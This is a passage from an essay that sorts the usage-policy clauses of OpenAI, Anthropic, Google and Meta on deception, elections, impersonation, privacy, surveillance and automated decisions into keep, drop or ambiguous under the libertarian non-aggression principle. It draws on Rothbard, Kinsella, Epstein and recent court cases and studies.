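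A made-up quotation attributed to a candidate usually takes nothing from the people who believe it. If anyone has a complaint, it is probably the candidate, and she has one only if she owns her reputation.

### What the companies ban

Anthropic has the broadest rules on false statements. It bans misleading information about any person, group, event, law or institution, false information about health or science, and "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at a particular target. Google bans misleading claims about government, democratic processes and harmful health practices, but only if the user makes them "in order to deceive". Meta lists disinformation and defamation under a general ban on intentional deception. OpenAI has no specific clause on misinformation, but it bans "deceit".

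Because Google's rule on health claims requires intent, someone who sincerely believes in the apricot extract could use Google's models to write about it without breaking the rule. Anthropic's health clause has no such requirement. Read literally, it would also stop a biology teacher from asking for five false claims about vaccines for her pupils to refute, whereas Google may make an exception for educational work.

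But an intent to deceive doesn't turn a lie into aggression, so Google's clause on government and health goes in the drop category, as do Anthropic's clauses on misleading information, conspiratorial narratives, and health and science. The fraud clauses would still cover the apricot salesman. Libertarians disagree about defamation, but it is only a small part of what Anthropic's clause on misleading information covers.

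Google also bans misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health and law. This clause is mixed because it covers both fraud, which violates the non-aggression principle, and lies that don't. A man who pretends to be a tax adviser at a party is only lying, but if he charges for his advice he commits fraud.

### Political campaigning and lobbying

OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying even when the content is true. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule applies to all users, not only official campaigns.

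A candidate may use ChatGPT to help with a speech she will give herself, summarise polls for her staff or suggest slogans. She may not use it to write campaign emails, personalise advertisements, run a chatbot that talks to voters or work out which voters should get which message, even if a person reviews each targeted message before it goes out. For example, she may have ChatGPT draft a speech promising to restore a bus route, but not 5,000 text messages making the same promise to voters.

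OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. This reason for caution applies even to messages that don't deceive or threaten anyone, but the non-aggression principle gives no ground for banning truthful campaigning. The clause as a whole is mixed because it also covers election interference, which can mean breaking into voting systems or threatening voters.

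Lobbying is harder to classify under Rothbard's view. He considered taxes aggression, so a steel company that lobbies for a tariff is, in his view, asking the government to take importers' money by force. Under Kinsella and Tinsley's test, the company might share the blame if its lobbying caused the tariff. But an importer who lobbies against the tariff is trying to prevent aggression, and OpenAI bans using its models for either kind of lobbying.

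Anthropic used to be stricter on political content than OpenAI is now. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) barred users from promoting any "candidate, party, issue, or position" and from asking for votes or donations. A letter to a newspaper in favour of a cycle lane would have broken that rule. In August 2025 Anthropic announced it was dropping the blanket ban, after users said it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The company said it would still prohibit deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting.

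Anthropic's current policy doesn't mention voter targeting by name, although its privacy rules could cover some of it. It has five clauses on elections:

- automated messages to voters or officials that hide their artificial origin
- content that falsely appears to come from a candidate, an official or a news outlet
- false or misleading political information
- disruption of elections, including interference with voting systems and counts
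- attempts to keep people from voting by deception or intimidation

A campaign may therefore use Claude to write the messages about the bus route, as long as they are accurate and the campaign doesn't hide that an AI wrote them.

The clause on disruption is a keep because it mainly covers tampering with voting systems and obstructing counts. Rothbard denied that governments justly own their equipment, but people who storm a counting hall also use force against the clerks inside. The clause on keeping people from voting is mixed because it bans both threats and false polling dates. The clauses on false political information and on hiding that content came from AI are drops. Kinsella might call bulk messages trespass, as he does spam, but Anthropic's clause would allow them if the sender disclosed that they came from AI.

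### Who owns a reputation

Rothbard opposed all libel law. In "Knowledge, True and False," a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* also published by Mises Daily, he imagined Smith calling Jones a thief while knowing the claim was false. Rothbard argued that Jones doesn't own his damaged reputation, because it consists of what other people think of him and he can't own their minds. He considered the lie grossly immoral but thought Smith should be legally free to print it.

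He also thought that a right to one's reputation would make people liable for too much. If Robinson makes a better mousetrap than Brown, customers think less of Brown's, and a bad review can ruin a book's reputation, yet nobody thinks Robinson or the reviewer should pay damages.

Classical liberals, who accept a somewhat larger state than strict libertarians do, can answer this. Epstein, in *Was New York Times v. Sullivan Wrong?*, points out that defamation involves at least a speaker, a victim and a third party who hears the lie. If a man falsely tells an employer that an applicant once stole from a till, and the employer believes him, the applicant loses the job. Epstein thinks freedom of speech, like freedom of action, stops at force and misrepresentation, so it doesn't include a right to tell deliberate lies about other people.

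Epstein's account deals well with the mousetrap, because Robinson won his customers with a better product rather than a lie. It is less clear what the job applicant owned. The vacant post and the wages belonged to the employer, and the liar got neither, so the lie isn't fraud in Rothbard's sense. Epstein needs a further right against losing opportunities through lies told to others, which the non-aggression principle doesn't contain.

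Most libertarians may side with Epstein anyway. Kinsella (2025), in *Block on Defamation*, names only a few opponents of libel law besides himself, Rothbard and Block, and notes that the philosopher David Kelley and the libertarian writer Jacob Hornberger support it. Despite opposing libel law, Block has sued the New York Times for libel, arguing that the libertarian case against libel suits protects only innocent people and that the newspaper belongs to the ruling class. Kinsella rejects this because he sees no limit to which companies could be called part of the state.

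Block and Pillard, in *Libel, Slander, and Reputation According to Rothbard's Theory of Libertarian Law*, look for a remedy in contract. In their example, each customer who buys a ticket from a cinema owner also sells her the property interest in his opinion of her. A rival who then lies to him about rats in her cinema damages something she owns. The argument is ingenious but hard to accept, because a customer can't guarantee what he will think next week. It also rests on a defence of voluntary slavery, which Rothbard rejected. A more ordinary contract works better. If a former employee accepts $10,000 on condition that he never disparages the firm, and later disparages it, he owes the money back.

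Meta's clause on defamation is therefore disputed. OpenAI mentions defamation too, but only within its mixed clause on threats and harassment.

### Impersonation and likeness

Impersonation is fraud when the impostor gets something by it, as when a caller clones a grandson's voice to get $3,000 from his grandmother. Using the same voice to wish her a happy birthday isn't fraud, because the caller takes nothing from her. Google's and Meta's bans on impersonation cover both calls, so those clauses are mixed.

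Using someone's voice can also breach a contract. An actor might record lines for a video game on condition that the studio uses the recordings nowhere else. The studio breaks that agreement if it trains a model on the recordings and uses it to imitate her voice in a casino advertisement.

OpenAI bans using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Like the bans on non-consensual intimate imagery, this clause is disputed because libertarians disagree about whether people own their likenesses. Anthropic's clause on content that falsely appears to come from a candidate is also disputed, because it mainly bans attributing statements to people who didn't make them. Anthropic's general clause on impersonation is disputed too, though it also covers invented personas and exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

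An attack video from the 2026 midterm elections would test all of these rules. In it, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, read out posts he had written years earlier. According to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), the words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in a corner, where many voters might miss them.

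Google allows impersonation with "explicit disclosure", and Anthropic's election clause covers synthetic media "not disclosed as synthetic". Under both, the video's status would depend on whether such a small label counts as disclosure. Meta's clause depends only on whether the person consented, and OpenAI's on whether the result could confuse people. Rothbard would see no aggression in the video. Even Epstein might hesitate to call it libel, since Talarico had written the words.

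### Fake personas and hidden sponsors

Anthropic's usage policy has six clauses on deceptive campaigns. They forbid users to invent people or organisations, hide who paid for a message, or spread content through outlets that pretend to be independent. They also forbid planting material on websites so that search engines and AI systems will repeat it, building tools for such campaigns, and selling them as a service.

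For example, a property developer might write to the council as 200 invented residents who favour his new tower. He has deceived the councillors about public opinion, but he hasn't taken anything from them. Rothbard would add that the developer shouldn't need their permission to build on his own land. If he also asks for donations in the residents' names, he defrauds the donors. If he uses those names to post on a website that admits only real people, he may be trespassing on its servers, at least by Kinsella's reasoning about consent. That would wrong the website's owner, but not its readers.

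People also have peaceful reasons to hide who they are. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the American Constitution under the shared name Publius. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for the estate of a woman Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. All six clauses are drops.

### Passing off AI work as human

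Google bans claiming that a human alone created AI-generated content, if the aim is to deceive. Meta bans presenting Llama 4's outputs as human work. Anthropic forbids convincing people that they are dealing with a human when they are not, and its separate guidelines require public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Developers who use Meta's newer Model API must also add any AI labels that the law requires, according to ConductAtlas's archived copy of the terms.

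Whether hiding the use of AI is fraud depends on what the other person paid for. A man who gives his wife a chatbot's poem as his own is lying to her, but a dating site that charges $2 a message to chat with "real women" and uses bots instead is defrauding its customers. Staying silent about AI is less clearly fraud, because a copywriter who sells a slogan without mentioning that an AI wrote it has still delivered the slogan. If the client paid extra for human work, the copywriter hasn't met that condition and should return the money. Google's and Meta's clauses are drops because they apply whether or not anyone paid for human work.

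Meta also requires developers to tell users about the known dangers of an AI system. This clause is mixed. A developer who sells a medical app knowing that it recommends dangerous doses resembles Kinsella's seller of rotten apples, but one who gives away a chatbot without disclosing that it sometimes gets dates wrong has taken no one's money.

A student who hands in a chatbot's essay usually takes nothing from the school. At most he breaks a promise, though Rothbard would let a private college expel him under terms he had accepted. Cheating becomes fraud when money depends on the work. A student who wins a $5,000 scholarship with an AI essay holds money that the donor gave on a condition he hasn't met. Classmates who fall a place in the rankings have no claim under the principle, because nobody owns a rank. OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty and Anthropic's ban on plagiarism and unattributed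 AI work are both drops.

### Lies told to millions

The best argument for many of these clauses is that AI allows deception on a large scale. One person can use an AI model to send a different lie to each of a million voters. This may harm elections, or everyone's ability to find out what is true, rather than an individual who could complain.

Recent evidence gives this argument some support. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study in which participants rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos and were swayed just as much by them. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which deepfakes hurt politicians' standing even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did nothing to repair the politicians'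 reputations.

The damage in that experiment had largely faded by the end of the week, but the effect of a fake that appears two days before an election wouldn't need to last that long. The clips also changed the politicians' words drastically, which made the deception easier to spot, so subtler fakes might work better. However, a change in opinion may not change a vote, and neither study shows that a fake has changed an election result.

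Rothbard predicted that people would believe fewer accusations if libel were legal, because they now assume that anyone falsely accused would sue. Arbel and Mungan, in *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law*, agree that such laws affect what audiences believe, and reject the common assumption that defamation law protects reputation. But in the experiment PsyPost describes, disbelief didn't protect the politicians, at least for the first few days, which is a problem for Rothbard's argument.

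Widespread disbelief also does harm. A politician filmed taking a bribe can call the footage a deepfake, a danger that Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) raises. An analyst told PolitiFact that candidates will spend more time answering false stories. Libertarians also cannot rely on voters to punish the liars. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) found that Americans especially disliked deceptive uses of AI, but that the parties responsible did not become significantly less popular.

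The non-aggression principle doesn't easily cover this kind of harm, because small wrongs add up under it only if each one is already aggression. A factory that drops a little soot on each of 10,000 roofs invades 10,000 people's property, which together is a serious invasion. But a lie that takes nothing from any listener isn't aggression, even if 10,000 people hear it. Nozick's argument about small risks doesn't help either, because he was adding up chances that someone's rights would be violated, and such a lie violates no one's rights.

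A libertarian could argue that election lies contribute to aggression. Elections decide who controls the police and the tax office, so a lie that wins an election may help a government use force against people who would have voted it out. Kinsella and Tinsley might count the liar as a cause of that aggression. But honest campaigning for the same candidate would have the same effect, so the objection is to the candidate's policies rather than the lie.

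Classical liberals have more grounds for restricting faked video. Epstein says in *Libertarianism and Character* that they would let the state manage common pool resources, such as a fishery that many boats share and can overfish. Trust in video is arguably similar, because each person who fakes a video gains a little but makes video less valuable as evidence for everyone else.

The comparison is good, but a government that punished false political claims would have to decide which claims were false, often about itself. A labelling rule is less dangerous because officials need only find out whether software made the video. Many American states already require labels on potentially deceptive political deepfakes, Axios reports, though there is almost no federal law on the subject. An AI company can ban deception on its own servers without help from the state.

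### Verdicts

| Company | Conduct the clause bans | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of a person's likeness without consent | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| OpenAI | Academic dishonesty | Drop |
| OpenAI | Political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or demobilisation | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Misleading information about people, groups, events or institutions | Drop |
| Anthropic | Conspiratorial narratives about a particular target | Drop |
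| Anthropic | Impersonation and fake personas that mislead audiences | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Anthropic | False information about medicine, health or science | Drop |
| Anthropic | Deceptive campaigns (six clauses) | Drop |
| Anthropic | Automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin | Drop |
| Anthropic | Content that falsely appears to come from a candidate, official or news outlet | Ambiguous (disputed) |
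| Anthropic | False or misleading political information | Drop |
| Anthropic | Disruption of elections | Keep |
| Anthropic | Suppressing votes by deception or intimidation | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Plagiarism and unattributed AI work | Drop |
| Google | Impersonation in order to deceive | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Google | Misleading claims of expertise | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Google | Misleading claims about government, democracy or harmful health practices | Drop |
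| Google | False claims that a human alone created content | Drop |
| Meta | Defamation | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Meta | Impersonation without consent | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Meta | Presenting outputs as human-generated | Drop |
| Meta | Failing to disclose known dangers of an AI system | Ambiguous (mixed) |

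## Privacy, surveillance and automated decisions

A private detective can learn a lot about a woman by reading her public posts and sitting in a parked car outside her office. She may find this frightening, but he uses no force and takes nothing from her. The non-aggression principle therefore offers privacy only limited protection. It protects facts about her only if someone has to trespass or break an agreement to get or reveal them.

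Rothbard set out this position in the chapter on knowledge that Mises Daily reprinted. He thought wiretapping should be a crime because it invades property, not because it violates a "vague and woolly" right to privacy. His other exception, which might also cover the leaked photograph, was for knowledge shared conditionally. A clinic that promises confidentiality and then sells its patients' records would presumably violate such a condition. Otherwise, Rothbard thought people may publish any fact they know, whether about private citizens or celebrities.

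Some libertarians call privacy a right. Napolitano (2026), a former judge, describes it as an aspect of personal liberty, and the Libertarian Party of Massachusetts calls it a fundamental human right. But both are mainly objecting to governments. In *Beyond Reductionism*, Peikoff draws on Ayn Rand to argue that laws against invasions of privacy would be "non-objective" and would erode the rights to liberty and property.

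### A phone, a profile and a street camera

A man who secretly installs an app on his girlfriend's phone to copy her messages commits trespass, as does anyone who puts spyware on another person's device. Reason's *Privacy, or the "Right to Know"?* puts bugging and opening other people's mail in the same class as burglary, whether a neighbour, the press or the government does it. But the verdict depends on who owns the phone. If the man bought it and only lent it to her, she would have to show that he broke a condition of the loan. An employer who reads everything on a company laptop has an even easier defence.

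Suppose a start-up copies ten million public profile photographs to build a tool that identifies strangers by their faces. The website may have a complaint if its terms forbid copying, but the people in the pictures don't, since they showed their faces to everyone. Peikoff (2011), in *Is Facebook Invading Your Right to Privacy?*, argued that property and contract protect privacy best. She was writing about a Facebook tool, switched on by default, that suggested names for the faces in users' photographs. A user who dislikes such a tool can look for a website with better terms, but a stranger in the background of someone else's holiday picture can't, because she has no contract with anybody.

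A café camera that films everyone on the pavement takes nothing from them. In *How Would a Free Society Deal With Unwelcome Looking?* (2024), published by the libertarian foundation FEE, Block argued that looking violates no rights, whether through binoculars, a camera or the naked eye. He applied this even to peeping Toms, and advised women who don't want strangers to see them at home to buy thick curtains. He expected private street owners to forbid such behaviour because their customers would want them to. But governments own most streets today, so pedestrians who dislike cameras can rarely choose a competing street.

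Curtains don't block every surveillance device. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents had conducted a search when they used a thermal imager from the street to detect the heat of marijuana lamps inside a man's home. But a thermal imager only picks up heat that has already left the house, so it invades nothing in Rothbard's sense. If a spy bounces a laser off the window to hear a conversation, the laser does touch the house, and by Kinsella's reasoning about spam the spy may be a trespasser. Rothbard's theory makes the verdict depend on this physical contact, though the people inside would hardly care about it.

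Critics also object to the scale of surveillance. The philosopher Shawn Kaplan argues for a right to obscurity in public, because facial recognition can catalogue everyone who takes part in political or religious activities. *The Public Harms of Private Surveillance* describes networks of doorbell cameras and licence-plate readers that run constantly. A neighbour who sees a woman leave a clinic learns one fact about her, while a linked network could show every clinic, church and bar she visited that year. This is the best argument for restricting private surveillance, but as with mass deception, the harm comes from many acts that the non-aggression principle permits.

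Google bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. This clause is mixed because it covers both tracking a girlfriend's phone and monitoring a café with a camera. Anthropic's clause on tracking and its ban on building tools for it are mixed for the same reason. OpenAI's ban on facial recognition databases without consent is classed as a drop.

Meta bans collecting, disclosing or inferring private information without a legal right to do so. This clause is also a drop, because it mainly concerns what people do with information, and another clause covers hacking. Meta's rules for apps on its AI glasses go further and ban secret recording and identifying people by their faces or voices, though Meta may approve exceptions, for instance for accessibility apps (Meta, 2026).

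Anthropic's three privacy clauses are mixed. Two cover gaining access to private data as well as sharing or collecting it. The third covers selling profiles of people without their agreement, but only when the profiles serve another banned use, which could be a scam or merely an insulting letter.

### The same camera in police hands

Todd and Heather Maxon kept cars on five acres in Michigan, where nobody could see them from outside. Their township hired a contractor to photograph the property by drone and used the pictures to accuse them of breaking a zoning rule. FEE's *Governments Are Using Drones to Spy on Americans* (2022) agrees with Block that spying in itself violates no rights. It objects to the township's spying because taxpayers were forced to fund it and because the township meant to enforce a law that violated the Maxons' liberty. In 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court let the township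 use the pictures, without deciding whether the flights were an unconstitutional search.

The objection about taxes applies to everything taxes fund, not just surveillance. If tax funding makes a drone flight aggression, it also makes a council leaflet about rubbish collection aggression, which Rothbard might have accepted. The objection about enforcement is better. A café owner who sees a customer smoking cannabis can ask him to leave, while the police can arrest him. When the police watch him, they are taking the first step in using force, and watching is aggression if the arrest would be.

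Rothbard accepted force against real criminals. In a passage of *For a New Liberty* on the Mises Institute's website, he was willing to let police tap a suspected jewel thief's phone, provided that the officers and any judge who had approved the tap went to prison if the suspect turned out to be innocent. This rule would discourage careless wiretaps, and probably most justified ones too, because police tap phones when they aren't yet sure the suspect is guilty.

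Libertarians who accept a minimal state think police are legitimate as long as they protect people's rights. *Political Freedom and Its Roots in Metaphysics* (1977) says the debate between this camp, led by Rand, and Rothbard's followers threatens libertarianism's apparent clarity. A minimal-state libertarian could accept police using a camera to find a kidnapper but not to find cannabis.

OpenAI's ban on real-time biometric identification in public spaces is disputed because police are the most likely users. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for decisions to investigate, arrest or sentence people is mixed because it covers decisions about both murderers and cannabis growers. Anthropic's ban on police uses that violate "liberty, civil liberties, or human rights" is classified as a keep.

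### Predicting crimes and censoring speech

Predictive policing means using data to guess who will commit crimes, or where. In Pasco County, Florida, sheriff's deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on a list of likely offenders and cited some families for overgrown grass or missing house numbers. The sheriff's office admitted in a 2024 settlement that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

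Rothbard would have condemned this because the people on the list hadn't begun to attack anyone and so posed no direct and immediate threat. Nozick was less strict. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he considered letting a society confine people it predicted to be dangerous, provided it compensated them. He suggested this might require a guarded area with resort hotels, which few governments would fund.

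The principle would keep a ban on predictive policing. Anthropic's ban is part of its mixed clause on tracking. OpenAI has a separate clause against predicting crime "based solely" on personal traits or profiling, which the principle would keep. That clause might also cover a shop that uses such a prediction only to decide whom to watch, but it is mainly about criminal justice. The word "solely" leaves a large gap. Pasco County's list drew on arrest records, so OpenAI's clause might not have covered it.

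The non-aggression principle supports keeping Anthropic's ban on finding content for a government to censor. Suppose a ministry has Claude search 10,000 posts for criticism of the army, so that police can order the writers to delete it. The writers have threatened nobody, and the order works only because the police can punish them for refusing. Rothbard and minimal-state libertarians would agree about this case. Anthropic still allows ordinary content moderation, in which a website decides what to publish on its own servers.

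### Exceptions for governments

The companies can also relax their rules for governments. OpenAI requires its approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses. The previous policy did not mention law enforcement in that requirement, according to a copy on Practice Source. OpenAI says approved customers must still obey its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on evading oversight. Anthropic may write different restrictions into government contracts, and Meta decides case by case whether government agencies can use Llama for prohibited purposes.

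On Rothbard's view, these exceptions favour the wrong customers. A private detective can't arrest anybody, yet he isn't allowed to use Claude to track an unfaithful husband, while an agency with armed officers can negotiate an exception. A minimal-state libertarian would answer that catching murderers is the agency's job and that a contract can limit what else it does. OpenAI's approval clause is disputed for this reason.

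The companies distinguish between governments. OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Rothbard regarded every state as a criminal gang, but a libertarian who accepts some governments can reasonably distinguish them from one that jails its critics.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about how far such exceptions should go. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would accept no restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by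 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech.

Under the principle, Anthropic is free to refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms. A minimal-state libertarian could add that the Pentagon is also free not to buy, but may not use the law to punish a supplier for its opinions.

### Doxxing

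Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, without consent. Anthropic bans it when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the target. The Federalist Society's *A Primer on Doxxing* similarly defines doxxing as usually requiring an intent to harm. By that definition, the many people who have tried to identify Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, weren't trying to dox him.

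The clause on doxxing is disputed. A reader asked Kinsella (2026) about doxxing after Danish police arrested an activist who had published the prime minister's phone number. Kinsella thought there might be a case for liability if the publisher intends to help or encourage others to harm the victim, which follows from his view of incitement. But Rothbard argued that the law should look at what someone does and not at his motives, so publishing a true address would be legal even if the publisher hoped a mob would go there.

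Kinsella's position is easier to accept, particularly if the publisher knows that a violent former husband is looking for the address. But it makes guilt depend on what the publisher was thinking, which is hard to prove. FIRE, an American free speech group, points out that anti-doxxing laws often punish people for publishing true information.

### Scores, faces and moods

A landlord who rates his tenants from one to ten is recording an opinion, and under the non-aggression principle he may share it with other landlords. A usage policy based on the principle would therefore drop Anthropic's ban on scoring people's trustworthiness without notice or consent, and OpenAI's ban on classifying people by their behaviour, traits or biometric data.

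Governments can use force to act on a person's score. By the end of 2018, Chinese authorities had blocked people on court blacklists from buying plane tickets about 17.5 million times. Airlines might have been willing to sell the tickets, but the law prohibited it. To judge these bans, a libertarian would still need to know why each person was on the list, since many had ignored court orders to pay their debts.

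Anthropic also bans sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. This rule would be dropped under the non-aggression principle, because guessing someone's religion from a photograph takes nothing from them. A government that used the guesses to decide whom to arrest would be committing aggression, but the ban applies to everyone, not just to such governments.

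OpenAI bans inferring people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic bans it everywhere, with the same exceptions, so a video game that detects when a player is bored could break Anthropic's rule but not OpenAI's. Both clauses would be dropped under the non-aggression principle, because a call centre worker who hates having software rate her mood can resign, though that may not help much if she needs the job.

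Her employer may have a better complaint against the software's maker. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that angry people scowl only about 30% of the time. A company commits fraud if it sells a product by promising that the product can reliably read emotions, while knowing that it can't.

### Decisions without a human

Google bans automated decisions that harm people's rights in areas such as employment, finance and housing, unless a human supervises them. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions in similar areas without human review. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of use, with some exceptions for decisions that favor the person affected. For example, software may approve an insurance claim by itself, but a qualified person must review a refusal.

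The non-aggression principle doesn't justify these rules, because refusing to hire someone or lend him money isn't force. Rothbard defended this view in Mises Institute's *Power and Coercion* with the example of a large company that fires a worker. The company has only declined to continue an exchange, as a worker does when he quits. Rothbard then asked what should happen if the person who wants the exchange pulls out a gun and demands it. He thought people must count either only violence or every refusal to deal as coercion.

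An applicant can think a refusal was unfair and that he deserves an explanation without thinking he has a right to threaten anyone. Rothbard's argument works better against a law, since governments ultimately back laws with force. It doesn't apply to an AI company that requires human review as a condition of using its own model.

Some decisions concern money that a company already owes. An insurer that turns away a new customer is refusing to deal, but one that rejects a valid claim keeps money it promised in return for the premiums. Rothbard could call that theft. But the wrong is the failure to pay, which would be the same if a human clerk had made the mistake. A policy based on the non-aggression principle would therefore drop both Google's and OpenAI's clauses.

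The case for human review rests on fairness and due process, the idea that people should learn why a decision went against them and have a chance to answer. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system without success. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against him. But if many employers use the same faulty software, applicants can't escape it by applying elsewhere, which weakens the usual libertarian answer that competition will help them.

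Due process matters even more when a government makes the decision. Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. Ben Green found in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are generally bad at catching such errors. A right to appeal may protect an applicant better than an official who approves whatever the software recommends.

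### The European list

Many of these clauses closely follow Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. The table compares the eight practices in OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* with the two companies' usage policies.

| Practice the Act bans | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation that impairs decisions | Bans manipulation in general | Bans it in similar words |
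| Harmful exploitation of age, disability or social or economic situation | Bans exploiting vulnerabilities in general | Bans it in similar words |
| Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment | Bans social scoring in general | Bans scoring without notice or consent |
| Predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | Bans it in similar words | Bans predictive policing in general |
| Untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | Bans any such database without consent | Bans facial recognition without consent |
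| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Bans it in similar words | Bans it everywhere |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Bans inferring sensitive attributes | Bans it in nearly the same words |
| Real-time biometric identification in public by police | Bans it for all users | Bans tracking people this way without consent |

The resemblance to the EU AI Act is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic's clause on biometric data even includes trade union membership, as the Act does. According to its changelog, OpenAI clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 of the Act began to apply.

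These clauses therefore have a legal source, but both companies apply them worldwide and often go beyond the Act. For example, the Act lets police use real-time identification to search for missing people, while OpenAI's clause has no such exception. A strict libertarian would object to the Act's exemption for military and national security uses, since the same Act restricts private businesses such as shops.

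Google's policy and Meta's Llama 4 policy don't list most of these practices. The terms for the Meta AI assistant used to list six of them. Somantix Ledger, a small newsletter that tracks such documents, reported in *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* in 2026 that Meta had deleted those six from its global terms. The next issue, *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, found that Meta had put six such prohibitions into a global acceptable use policy.

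Breaking Article 5 of the EU AI Act can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That risk is a strong business reason for a usage policy to prohibit inferring people's moods, but Rothbard would say that such inference isn't aggression and that the government commits aggression by collecting the fine.

### Verdicts

| Company | Conduct the clause bans | Verdict |
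|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | National security, law enforcement or intelligence uses without approval | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| OpenAI | Facial recognition databases without consent | Drop |
| OpenAI | Real-time biometric identification in public spaces | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| OpenAI | Social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes | Drop |
| OpenAI | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Drop |
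| OpenAI | Predicting crime solely from traits or profiling | Keep |
| OpenAI | High-stakes automation without human review | Drop |
| Anthropic | Violating privacy, misusing private data and selling profiles (three clauses) | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Tracking people without consent, including predictive policing | Ambiguous (mixed) |
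| Anthropic | Building tools for prohibited surveillance | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Doxxing | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Anthropic | Scoring people without notice or consent | Drop |
| Anthropic | Inferring emotions | Drop |
| Anthropic | Censorship for a government | Keep |
| Anthropic | Sorting people by biometric data | Drop |
| Anthropic | Law enforcement uses that violate liberty or human rights | Keep |
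| Google | Tracking or monitoring people without consent | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Google | Harmful automated decisions without human supervision | Drop |
| Meta | Collecting, disclosing or inferring private information without a legal right | Drop |

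## How much of each policy rests on force, and how much on offence

Google's policy is short enough to sort in one table. The numbers follow the policy's order, so 3.2 is the second clause under the third heading.

| Clause | Conduct it bans | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Child sexual abuse or exploitation | Keep | A child can't consent, so the abuse is force |
| 1.2 | Violent extremism or terrorism | Keep | Terrorists attack people who have attacked nobody |
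| 1.3 | Non-consensual intimate imagery | Ambiguous (disputed) | Libertarians disagree about whether people own their likenesses |
| 1.4 | Self-harm | Drop | Nobody can commit aggression against themselves |
| 1.5 | Illegal activities | Ambiguous (mixed) | The clause treats burglary and cannabis alike |
| 1.6 | Violating others' rights, including privacy and intellectual property | Ambiguous (disputed) | Libertarians disagree about whether anyone can own an idea |
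| 1.7 | Tracking people without consent | Ambiguous (mixed) | Spyware invades a phone, but a street camera invades nothing |
| 1.8 | Harmful automated decisions without human supervision | Drop | Refusing someone a job or a loan isn't force |
| 2.1 | Spam, phishing or malware | Keep | Phishing steals, and malware invades computers |
| 2.2 | Harm to infrastructure or services | Keep | The attacker damages or blocks other people's property |
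| 2.3 | Getting round safety filters | Company's own terms | The clause protects Google's service |
| 3.1 | Hatred or hate speech | Drop | Hateful content alone threatens nobody and takes nothing |
| 3.2 | Harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse or insults | Ambiguous (mixed) | Intimidation can be a threat, but an insult only offends |
| 3.3 | Violence or its incitement | Keep | The clause is mainly about violence |
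| 3.4 | Sexually explicit content | Drop | Stories about invented adults wrong nobody |
| 4.1 | Frauds, scams or other deceptive actions | Keep | A scam takes property by deceit |
| 4.2 | Impersonation in order to deceive | Ambiguous (mixed) | Some impostors take money and others take nothing |
| 4.3 | Misleading claims of expertise | Ambiguous (mixed) | A fake adviser commits fraud only if he gets something by it |
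| 4.4 | Misleading claims about government, democracy or harmful health practices | Drop | Such a lie usually takes nothing from the people who believe it |
| 4.5 | False claims that a human alone created content | Drop | The clause applies whether or not anyone paid for human work |

Under the principle, six of the 20 clauses would stay and six would go. Seven are ambiguous, and one belongs to Google's own terms. Only the clauses on hate speech and sexually explicit content rest mainly on offence, and the clause on harassment and insults rests partly on it. An objection to Google policing hurt feelings or disgust therefore applies to three clauses at most.

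### The four policies together

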